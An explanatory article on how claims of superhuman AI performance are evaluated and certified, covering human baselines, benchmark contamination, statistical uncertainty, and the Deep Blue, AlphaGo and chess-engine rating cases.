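# How claims of superhuman machine performance have been certified

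## What a claim of superhuman performance says

In artificial intelligence (AI), superhuman performance means doing a stated task better than the best people can under stated conditions. Certification is the process by which people other than the claimant come to accept a performance claim on stated evidence. The procedures differ widely, and one that can establish a claim about chess may establish very little about medicine. A chess program beat the world champion in a public match in 1997, researchers who predict protein shapes submit their predictions to independent assessors, and hospitals run clinical trials.

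*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes "super-human performance" as a vague term. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that a pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic, but proving it would require choosing the problems and the human opponents, deciding whether speed or accuracy counts for more and whether people may use pencil and paper, and having someone check the answers.

### The five parts of a claim

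Those choices correspond to the task, the people the machine is compared with, the measure, the conditions and the judge. If a claim doesn't specify one of them, two readers can agree on every observed fact and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

Whether a machine beats a person at arithmetic can depend on which operations are tested. Kojima, in *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*, describes a contest in Tokyo in November 1946 between Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion of the Japanese abacus, and Thomas Wood, an American private using an electric calculating machine. Matsuzaki won four events (addition, subtraction, division and a mixed set), and Wood won one, multiplication. If the contest had tested only multiplication, the machine would have won. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that claims of general machine intelligence likewise depend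 on tasks the claimant picks, and that a result is only as general as that set of tasks.

Both men in Tokyo were near the top of their trades; Wood had been selected through a contest to find the best calculator operator in Japan. Many comparisons in AI have used weaker human opponents. A human baseline is the measured performance of the people a system is compared with. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the baselines in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a ten-part test of language understanding. The best systems had overtaken people on six of the ten parts. On one part, people had earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which Declerck and colleagues think could be one reason for the large gap. On almost every part, the systems answered all the questions while people answered a sample, in one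 case 3% of them.

Two performances can rank differently on speed than on accuracy. In one of the Tokyo subtraction heats, Matsuzaki finished 34 seconds ahead of Wood and would have won on time alone, but each man got one of five answers wrong, and the heat ended without a decision.

Conditions cover time, tools, computing power and human help. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. This rule is awkward to apply, since a person with a calculator is no longer doing mental arithmetic. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, leave open which tools people may use and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They prefer to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern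 safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative.

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, the human participants had a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. The machine trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks, but this result doesn't show how people would have done without AI help. A machine's result can also depend on human help. Wood had to key in the numbers by hand, so the Tokyo times depended on his speed as well as the machine's. Computing power matters too. A chess program examines more positions on a faster computer, so its strength depends on both the program and the hardware.

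Any schoolteacher can check a sum, but for harder tasks somebody has to set the questions, hold the answers and declare the result. A company that does all three for its own system is certifying itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this concentration of roles as a governance risk, but not as evidence that the result is false. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, proposes a more modest remedy, which is that developers who use a human baseline should publish the human scores with their uncertainty and list any important differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

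### Better than whom

At the 2004 world championship in mental calculation, Alberto Coto of Spain won the multiplication event by correctly multiplying eight of ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in fifteen minutes. A machine that got five right in that time would beat nearly everyone, including most accountants, but would lose to Coto. It would be fair to call the machine "better than humans" if the comparison were with the average adult or the trained professional, but not if it were with the best individual.

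Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by how their performance compares with that of humans. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English leaves out people who do not read English. The paper rates Deep Blue "Exceptional", although it beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, and reserves "Superhuman" for later programs such as Stockfish. Calculator software is at level zero, "No AI", because the scale classifies AI systems and a machine can be unbeatable at arithmetic without being one.

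Other researchers have used different comparison groups. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the breadth of human abilities, against a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Either choice is defensible for the purpose, but neither would support a claim about how a machine compares with the best people. In 2019, Wang and colleagues took some care to specify the level of their comparison group, writing that systems had passed "non-expert humans" on an earlier language test.

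The best individual's performance is hard to estimate even with a good sample, because the next person tested may do better. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the highest human score and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, report that AI models solving detective puzzles rose during nine months of 2025 from the lowest quarter of their human comparison group to about the top 5%. This result does not show how the models would compare with the best puzzle solvers in the world.

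Outperforming a team is an even higher standard. Ten people adding a long column of numbers can split it up and check one another, and so beat the fastest of the ten working alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The paper fixes the year because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep changing.

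A test also has a ceiling, the highest score it can register, and it cannot tell apart strong performers who reach it. If Coto and a calculator both get ten easy sums out of ten, the test cannot show which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) for language models and found that on nearly half, the leading models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. They also point out that a benchmark may still separate machines that have all passed the human mark. A perfect score can therefore show only that a performer is at least as good as the test can measure, and that level depends on how hard the questions were.

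### What a fair test needs

Every score depends on a reference standard, the answer that scorers treat as correct for both machine and human, such as 85 for 37 + 48. In medicine, the reference standard is itself a measurement. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that is free of error. Reference answers are sometimes wrong, as Declerck and colleagues found with a language-test question asking whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The answer marked correct was "true", although the accompanying passage called shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The researchers argue that such mistakes need not lower machine and human scores equally, because a system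 can pick up accidental patterns that link its training examples to the test, which people cannot do.

In a blind test, the participants do not know the answers when they respond, and ideally nobody else does either. An umpire can arrange one by rolling dice to make up the sums after the contestants have sat down. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to disclose whether the people reading the new test knew the reference result, and whether the people establishing the reference result knew the new test's result.

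Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Developers may scrape a benchmark's files from the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, or deliberately add the questions to raise a score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case. Given one problem from the programming test HumanEval, the Chinese model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. The same thing happened with 96% of the test's problems. The model's score fell from 100% to under 4% when the researchers gave no credit for any problem it had reproduced. The lower figure is deliberately harsh, since the model might have been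 able to solve some of those problems without having memorized them, but the 100% score is no longer evidence of programming skill.

Chance is the remaining difficulty. A confidence interval is the range of true values that the observed results leave plausible, usually at 95%: a champion who gets 19 sums right out of 20 has shown an accuracy of somewhere between 76% and 99%. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, calculates such ranges with the Wilson formula. For k correct answers out of n, with p = k/n, the ends of the range are

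(p + z²/2n ± z √[(p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z sets the level of confidence and 1.96 gives 95%. A calculator with 20 out of 20 gets a range of 84% to 100%, which overlaps most of the champion's, so twenty sums cannot establish which of them is more accurate. If the champion got 190 right out of 200, the range would narrow to between 91% and 97%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that statistics are an afterthought in AI evaluation and that almost no tool for small-scale testing quantifies uncertainty. Proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST now recommend confidence intervals. These intervals account only for chance in which questions were selected, so a leaked test or a faulty answer key can still produce a narrow interval around the wrong score.

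### Winning once and staying ahead

A machine that wins once may not be stronger in general, and even if it is, it may not stay stronger on unfamiliar cases or against someone trying to make it fail.

The electric calculator won the multiplication event in 1946. It is much less clear that it was generally faster at multiplication, since in the second heat both men got everything right and the abacus user finished one second ahead. Kojima sensibly concluded much less from the contest about multiplication and division than about addition and subtraction, where he considered the abacus's superiority indisputable. Showing that a competitor is generally better takes repeated trials, and AI systems need many of them because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the same system can produce wildly different results when it attempts the same task several times.

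Even many repeated tests on familiar material don't show how a system will perform on unfamiliar cases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports success rates on 89 programming tasks before and after other researchers altered the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could come from the altered tasks being harder, and testing people on both versions would help show whether they are. Without that test, the figures give reason to doubt the original scores, but they don't reliably measure how inflated those scores were.

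Human exams can also mislead when used to test machines. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that exams such as the American bar exam are valid for people only because people who do well on them tend to have other abilities. For example, a person who can multiply eight-digit numbers can certainly count change from a shopping list, but a calculator can do the same multiplication without being able to read the list.

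An opponent who wants the machine to fail will look for such gaps. Many cheap calculators return 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3, where a schoolchild would answer 1. The event Coto won involved multiplying two eight-digit numbers, and an ordinary eight-digit calculator could not show any of the answers in full because they have fifteen or sixteen digits. Neither failure makes the calculator less useful at a shop till, where nobody is trying to defeat it.

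### Two ways to be wrong

Certification can go wrong by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Leaked questions and poorly motivated human opponents make false acceptance more likely. False rejection often results from poor elicitation, when testers lack the effort, tools or prompting needed to draw out a system's best performance. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that they rated "Expert" in principle and perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that would produce its best work. A test with a low ceiling can also lead to false rejection, because if humans already score near the maximum, a better machine cannot score much higher.

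Medical researchers measure the two errors separately. Bossuyt and colleagues define sensitivity as the proportion of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity as the proportion of people without it who test negative. By analogy, a sensitive certification procedure passes most machines that are superhuman, and a specific one fails most that are not.

A test of superhuman performance can pass a machine that is no better than the champion or fail one that is. With a fixed amount of evidence, making one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common. Suppose a calculator races a champion over several heats, and compare a machine that only equals the champion, winning half its heats in the long run, with one that wins nine in ten.

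| Rule for granting the certificate | Chance that the equal machine passes | Chance that the better machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Win at least 3 heats of 5 | 50% | 1% |
| Win all 5 heats | 3% | 41% |
| Win at least 15 heats of 20 | 2% | 1% |

Requiring a machine to win all five heats nearly eliminates false acceptance, but it also rejects the better machine two times in five. Running twenty heats reduces both errors. The calculation assumes that the heats are independent and that the sums and the opponent are the right ones. If the machine's makers had seen the sums beforehand, running fifteen more heats would not reveal this.

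## Matches against champions: Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a $100,000 prize for the first computer program to defeat a world chess champion in a regulation match. The prize went in 1997 to the IBM researchers whose machine, Deep Blue, had beaten Garry Kasparov that May (Peterson, 1997). In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, won a similar match at the board game Go against Lee Sedol of South Korea.

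A challenge match fixes most parts of a claim before play begins. The machine is compared with the champion, who earned the title against the other leading players. The rules of the game define the task and the measure of success, and the time limit is the main condition. Nobody has to grade the result, and because the moves are public, anyone who doubts the quality of a win can replay the game. A prize with published terms also stops the claimant from redefining success afterwards. *Rules for Awarding the Fredkin Prize for Chess* (Berliner, 1991) set out the terms six years before anyone met them.

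The Fredkin Prize also had lower tiers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University who had built Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, won a $10,000 award in 1989. Hsu (1988), in *Deep Thought claiming Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, wrote that the award required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, and that the claim would not be official until the US Chess Federation had certified the results. The number of games made this smaller prize a better test of playing strength than the large one, which could be won in a single short match.

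The procedure also requires a champion who is able to play. In checkers, Marion Tinsley had lost only a handful of games since 1975 when he defended his title against the program Chinook in a 40-game match in 1992. Peterson reports that Tinsley withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws. He died a year later. Chinook beat the best of the remaining players and became champion, but nobody knows whether it would have beaten Tinsley.

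### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the machine won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten the reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its play, found weaknesses, and won three of the other five games and drew two. Most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, was more hopeful for the machine, but he said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a drawn match was the most likely outcome.

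By May 1997 IBM had roughly doubled the machine's speed, to as many as 200 million positions a second, and had hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to find faults in the machine's play. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu, who designed the chess chips, recalls that Benjamin played against the machine, taking back moves and trying again until he found the position it had misjudged. The team then adjusted the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores a position without looking further ahead.

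Kasparov won the first game in New York. In the second he aimed for a closed position, in which blocked pawns leave little to calculate and long-term planning matters more. Computers had a reputation for playing such positions badly. Deep Blue lined up its heavy pieces behind a column that was still blocked and kept the option of opening it, an idea Hsu credits to Benjamin's coaching. Kasparov spent the whole game defending. A commentator in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* calls the game an "absolute positional masterpiece". Kasparov wrote in *Time* that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger".

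Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. His assistants told him at lunch the next day. Schaeffer and Plaat treat the draw as certain, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the final position only "possibly drawn". If Kasparov had drawn the game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have finished 3–3 and the Fredkin Prize would not have been awarded.

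The next three games were draws, although Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth. The sixth lasted 19 moves and about an hour. Kasparov's seventh move, a pawn push, allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a lasting attack on his king. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. But the Chessprogramming wiki quotes a later explanation from Kasparov, who said he had known about the sacrifice. He expected the knight to retreat because he believed a computer would not give up a piece unless it had calculated a concrete gain. Hsu also calls the move a gamble. He says that commercial programs of the time lost from the winning side of this position because they grabbed material and let the attack lapse, and that the 1996 Deep Blue would probably have done the same.

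Deep Blue had won by 3½ points to 2½.

### Six complaints and the replies to them

Kasparov suggested after the third game that people had made some of Deep Blue's moves in the second. He argued that the same machine could not find a bishop move that only the world's best players could find and then overlook an easy draw a few moves later. Schaeffer and Plaat reply that a search program should produce this pattern. Deep Blue first chose a queen move that won material, but the value of that move dropped as it searched further, so it spent about 15 minutes instead of its usual three looking for something better. It could search far enough to see the merits of the bishop move, but the draw by perpetual check was slightly too deep for it to find. They add that Kasparov missed the "easy" draw himself. Chabris (2002), in *A Match for All Seasons*, reports that he sat in the Deep Blue control room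 throughout the match and saw no human intervention.

The machine's logs, which recorded its calculations, could have settled much of this at once. IBM agreed during the match to print and seal them, but Kasparov complained weeks later that he still did not have the complete set. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM published them only after it had decommissioned the machine. Analysts who went through them found that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes, which makes secret help from a grandmaster seem less likely. But the logs came from one of the contestants, and they were much weaker evidence once outsiders could no longer set up the same position on the same machine and check whether it chose the same move.

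The rules allowed IBM's team to change the program between games. Kasparov also had help between games, from the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian among others, and a human player would think it absurd to be barred from adjusting his plans during a match. In Hsu's view, both sides had people behind them, in different roles. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it means the match measured the machine together with the staff who maintained it. The program Kasparov faced in the sixth game may also have differed somewhat from the one he faced in the first.

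Preparation was more lopsided. Anyone could buy collections of grandmaster games on disc, including Kasparov's, but he had no games by the new Deep Blue to study. According to a report on the project that Tueschen (1998) quoted in an internet newsgroup, the team had assembled the full machine only two weeks before the match, its software still had bugs, and the team was unwilling to hand over the games it played in those two weeks. IBM's explanation is plausible, but the imbalance remained. In 1996 Kasparov had improved from game to game as he learned how the machine played, so a match that denied him the chance to learn beforehand may have understated what he could do.

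IBM was the host, the sponsor and the opponent. Schaeffer and Plaat concede that IBM was paying every impartial person at the match, though they do not question the officials' integrity and note that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million. Kasparov complained of a hostile atmosphere but also wrote, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions." The conflict of interest did less damage than it would have done in a contest with subjective marking, because the rules of chess determine who has won regardless of who pays the arbiter. It mattered mainly for the logs, where people had to take IBM's word.

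Kasparov proposed a rematch of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and access beforehand to the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games. IBM declined. According to Campbell, the company had shown that a computer could beat the champion in a match and wanted to move on to other research. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reports a later open letter in which Hsu wrote that a rematch was unlikely because Kasparov had effectively backed down. The match was never repeated, and Chabris reports that many saw this as a lost chance to find out whether people could adapt to the machine's style.

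None of these complaints gives good reason to think Deep Blue's victory was fraudulent, but several are reasons to draw only narrow conclusions from it. Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated IBM's team, but when they asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human player, they answered "No, at least not yet." IBM had paid for the right to play Kasparov, whereas a human challenger would first have had to beat other leading grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat thought a player such as Anatoly Karpov might have given the machine trouble. They also thought Kasparov had chosen his openings badly because, to confuse the computer, he avoided the positions he knew best. The question was still open in 2002, when Kramnik, by then world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. Chabris reports that experts still considered the human the stronger player.

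### AlphaGo against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and it is hard to write a formula that shows who is ahead. Peterson noted that, of the leading game programs at a 1997 conference, the Go program was the furthest from championship level. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated each side's chance of winning.

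DeepMind tested AlphaGo privately in London in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour of thinking time. They also played five much faster informal games, and Fan Hui won two of them. DeepMind reported both results in *Nature* the following January. Headlines gave the score as 5–0, which was reasonable because the players had agreed beforehand which games were formal, but the score across all ten games was 8–2.

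Few professionals thought this meant Lee Sedol might lose. Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks and had made his career in Europe, where the standard is well below that of East Asia. Lee held the highest rank and had won 18 international titles. Professionals who reviewed the published games found mistakes that they thought a top player would punish, and Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. They may well have been right about the October games, but AlphaGo trained for five more months before the match, so Lee played a later version than the one they had assessed.

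The match took place in Seoul in March 2016, for a $1 million prize put up by Google. The players had agreed to finish all five games whatever the score. AlphaGo won the first three, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

Two moves became famous. The first was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones. Players were conventionally taught that such a move gives away too much territory along the side. DeepMind reported that the program's network, trained on human games, had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a person would play there. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. The stone later proved well placed for fighting elsewhere on the board.

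At move 78 of the fourth game, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre, and the program began to play badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but that its evaluation had not reflected this until about move 87. Later analysis suggested that the wedge would have failed against the best reply. It won the game because it led to a position that AlphaGo badly misjudged, and researchers later learned to exploit this kind of weakness deliberately.

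Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, had said during the Seoul match that AlphaGo would not beat him. He played a newer version in Wuzhen in May 2017 and lost 3–0. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this is weak evidence that the game was close, because AlphaGo was designed to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the size of its lead. At the same event, a team of five leading Chinese professionals who could discuss every move also lost to AlphaGo. DeepMind then retired it from competition.

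AlphaGo's match against Lee raised few of the disputes that had followed Deep Blue's. Google paid for the match and its subsidiary played in it, much as IBM had both paid and played in New York, and Lee had no games to study more recent than those against Fan Hui. But DeepMind returned for a second championship match, and few people suspected human help. Kasparov's suspicion had rested on the idea that a great player could have found Deep Blue's best move, whereas hardly any Go professional would have suggested AlphaGo's move 37.

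### What a short match can measure

The Elo system, which chess adopted internationally around 1970, turns results into numbers for playing strength. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains its one assumption: the difference between two players' ratings determines the share of the points that each should expect to score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected share is

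E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players expect half the points, and a player rated 200 points higher expects about 76%. Turning the formula round gives the rating difference that a score of p implies:

d = 400 log₁₀ [p / (1 − p)]

Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, or 58.3%, which corresponds to a rating 58 points above his. Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating as 2820, so Deep Blue performed at about 2880. No human reached that level until Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating Regan gives as 2882.

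Six games are very few, however. Deep Blue had two wins, three draws and a loss, and the standard deviation of those six scores is 0.34. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average score of 0.583, from 0.31 to 0.86, and the formula converts these shares into rating differences of about −140 and +310. On this evidence, Deep Blue's true strength could have been anywhere from 2680, an ordinary rating for a strong grandmaster, to 3130, far above any person's rating. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the method is rough for so small a sample and assumes that the games were independent, whereas Kasparov wrote that the second game "left a scar" and spoiled his concentration in those that followed.

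If Deep Blue had kept scoring at the same rate, with the same proportion of draws, it would have needed about 66 games before the confidence interval excluded equal strength. The ten-game rematch Kasparov proposed would have shown which was stronger only if one side had won by about 7½ to 2½.

Another way to see the problem is to calculate how often a player only as good as the opponent would do as well by luck. For Go this is simple, because these matches could not produce draws. Five games between equals have 32 equally likely sequences of results. Five of these give a named player a 4–1 win and one gives 5–0, so that player would win by 4–1 or better 19% of the time. The figure for Deep Blue in the table assumes that half the games between equals end in draws, as three of the six did in New York.

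| Match | Machine's score | Chance that an equal player does as well or better | Implied Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 39% | +58 |
| AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 | 3% | no finite value |
| AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, all games | 8–2 | 5% | +241 |
| AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 19% | +241 |
| AlphaGo v. Ke Jie | 3–0 | 12.5% | no finite value |

A perfect score has no finite Elo value because the formula would have to divide by zero. Regan notes that rating bodies use other formulas for this case.

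By the usual statistical standards, only the formal games against Fan Hui, the weakest of the four opponents, would count as good evidence that the machine was the stronger side. People should also have been more careful about Kasparov's 4–2 win over Deep Blue in 1996. Under the table's assumption about draws, a player no better than Deep Blue would have won by at least that margin 19% of the time, yet the result helped persuade most experts that Kasparov would win comfortably the following year.

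Before the Seoul match, however, people believed that AlphaGo was much weaker than Lee, not his equal. DeepMind's *Nature* paper rated the strongest tested version at about 3140, on a scale where Lee stood at roughly 3500. A player rated 360 points lower has an 11% chance of winning each game and would win a match 4–1 or better about once in 1,400 attempts. Five games were therefore plenty to show that the AlphaGo in Seoul was stronger than professionals had expected, but far too few to show whether it was better than Lee or merely as good. A player who wins 80% of games in the long run would produce a 4–1 result 41% of the time, and an equal player would do so 16% of the time, so the result favours the stronger player by less than three to one.

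### Judging the moves as well as the score

Many experts drew firmer conclusions than this, with good reason. A match score omits nearly everything that happened in the games. Deep Blue got one point for the second game, in which it outplayed Kasparov for 45 moves, and one point for the sixth, in which he went wrong on the seventh move. The two wins count equally in the score, but a grandmaster learns a great deal from the second game and rather little from the sixth. In a game of Go, each player makes about a hundred decisions, and a strong professional can assess most of them. If one side keeps finding better moves, luck is a poor explanation for its success, even over only five games.

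The quality of the machines' play seems to be the evidence that changed minds. Hans Berliner, a computer chess pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, told Peterson that Deep Blue had "played as if it had some goals", and thought that deep search alone could hardly account for it. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that few people shown the second game would have guessed which side was the computer. After losing the second game in Seoul, Lee said that he had never felt ahead in it, which suggests that he did not lose through a single slip.

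The moves in a match can also be evidence that the winner was not the better player. Schaeffer and Plaat declined to call Deep Blue the better player partly because, in their view, Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his opportunities. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, compared the games with the published logs and with the choices of a much stronger modern program, and found another win that Kasparov had missed, which gives their view some support. Because the moves were public, people could keep checking this part of the evidence long after IBM had retired the machine.

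But experts can misjudge moves. One of Deep Blue's designers has said that a bug made the machine play a random move in the first game of 1997, and that Kasparov mistook it for deep strategy. The Conversation reports speculation that this mistake decided the match. Commentators made the opposite error with AlphaGo's move 37, mistaking a strong move for a blunder. Both errors came from judging a single surprising move as it was played, and later play or analysis corrected them. Judgements about whole games are more reliable, especially when the loser agrees with them.

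This method also becomes less useful as programs surpass the experts judging them. In 1997 grandmasters could still follow Deep Blue's play well enough to say where it was good and where it was bad. By the time AlphaGo met Ke Jie, professionals were learning from its games, and their judgment of any one move was less reliable than the program's evaluation. By then, the remaining doubters were persuaded mostly by its accumulated results, including 60 straight wins in fast online games against leading professionals.

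## Ratings, handicap games and judges weaker than the player

Deep Blue never played another match, so evidence about whether a computer could be better than the best human player had to come from other programs. The early results were inconclusive. Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and in 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz. People still influenced the machines' results. *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003), from the international chess federation FIDE, reports that Kasparov offered a draw in the last game against Junior, and that the program's team refused, then agreed to a draw two moves later.

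The statistician Jeff Sonas doubted that computers would inevitably pull ahead. In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) collected all the games he could find, except very fast ones, between programs on state-of-the-art hardware and players rated 2700 or higher. A decade earlier, leading grandmasters had been about 300 points stronger than the best programs. Computers had since closed that gap, but the last seven matches had all ended in ties, and Sonas concluded that the best people were now improving about as fast as the machines.

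Seven ties were good evidence that the two sides were close in 2003, even though luck played some part, because equal players who draw half their games tie a six-game match only 23% of the time. The ties were much weaker evidence about the future, since a few years of parity can't show whether programs will keep improving.

The ties soon ended. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* reports that the special-purpose machine Hydra and the program Fritz, running on a laptop, each scored 3½ out of 4 against top grandmasters at Bilbao in October 2004. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. Under the same assumption about draws, a player no better than Adams would do that well about once in 315 matches.

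Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik, the reigning world champion, 4–2 in Bonn in late 2006. Kramnik had better conditions than Kasparov had in 1997, since he received a copy of the program to study beforehand. But Kasparov had also won 4–2 in 1996, and an equal player would do at least that well about one time in five. Kramnik lost one game by overlooking checkmate on the next move, and the other while taking risks to level the match. His defeat got more attention than Adams's but was weaker evidence. The results together persuaded experts, and no reigning champion has since played a serious match on level terms against a leading program.

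### Why engine ratings and human ratings are different scales

A rating list gives each player the number that best fits the results of all the games in the list. Elo predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. If engines (chess-playing programs) play only each other, their results can show which is stronger and by how much, but comparing them with people requires games against people.

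The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began its rating list in 1984. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games among 435 computers. Far fewer games linked the list to human ratings. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) quotes the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explaining in August 2000 that the level of the list still depended on 337 tournament games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. The best programs were not doing as well against people as their ratings implied. Karlsson therefore lowered the whole list by 100 points, based on about 100 newer games between computers and people.

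Lowering every rating by the same amount corrects the overall level of a list but not the gaps between ratings. Sonas estimated that better hardware and software were adding a combined 70 points or so a year to the top SSDF ratings. An engine that searches 17 moves ahead has a large advantage over one that searches 15, because its search covers everything the other's does and more. The extra depth matters less against a person, who isn't looking nearly that far ahead. If a gain of 100 points against engines becomes only 60 against people, a list that is accurate for one program will overrate every stronger one.

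The human results supported this suspicion. Sonas calculated that top programs had performed at a rating of 2444 against people in 1995–97 and 2647 in 1998–2000, but had gained only 62 more points by 2001–03. All of this last gain came against weaker players, while people rated above 2550 were doing as well as they had five years earlier. More than 80% of the opponents in the games behind the 2000 correction were rated below 2550, so even the new anchor was weak evidence of how programs would perform against the stronger players most relevant to the claim.

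Sonas preferred to estimate a program's strength from games against both computers and people, and found that games against people were twice as informative, though they had problems too. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) describes two tournaments in Argentina in which the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10. Its opponents in one were about 120 points weaker on average, so its performance rating was 2620 in that event and 2740 in the other. A single rating is also inaccurate if a program's strength depends on its opponent, and the strongest programs did worse than the formula predicted against much weaker people and better than it predicted against players above 2600.

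Results between engines also depend on how the engines are set up. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, had beaten the leading engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics, including one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, which prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. Stockfish was also a year-old version, with no library of opening moves and little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody could say that they had equal computing power.

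DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in *Science* a year later. In 1,000 games with three hours a side and more memory for Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The results imply an advantage of 100 Elo points in the first match and 52 in the second. The critics seem to have been right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's superiority, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program.

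### Handicap games

The best engines are now so strong that games without a handicap against people can barely measure their strength. An engine at the level discussed in Friedel's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) would concede one point in about 625 games to Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Less extreme results are also imprecise. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that the grandmaster scored 4 points in 44 games against an early version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. This implies a gap of 400 rating points, but one more or one fewer point for Tang would have changed the estimate by about 50, compared with only 16 if the score had been even.

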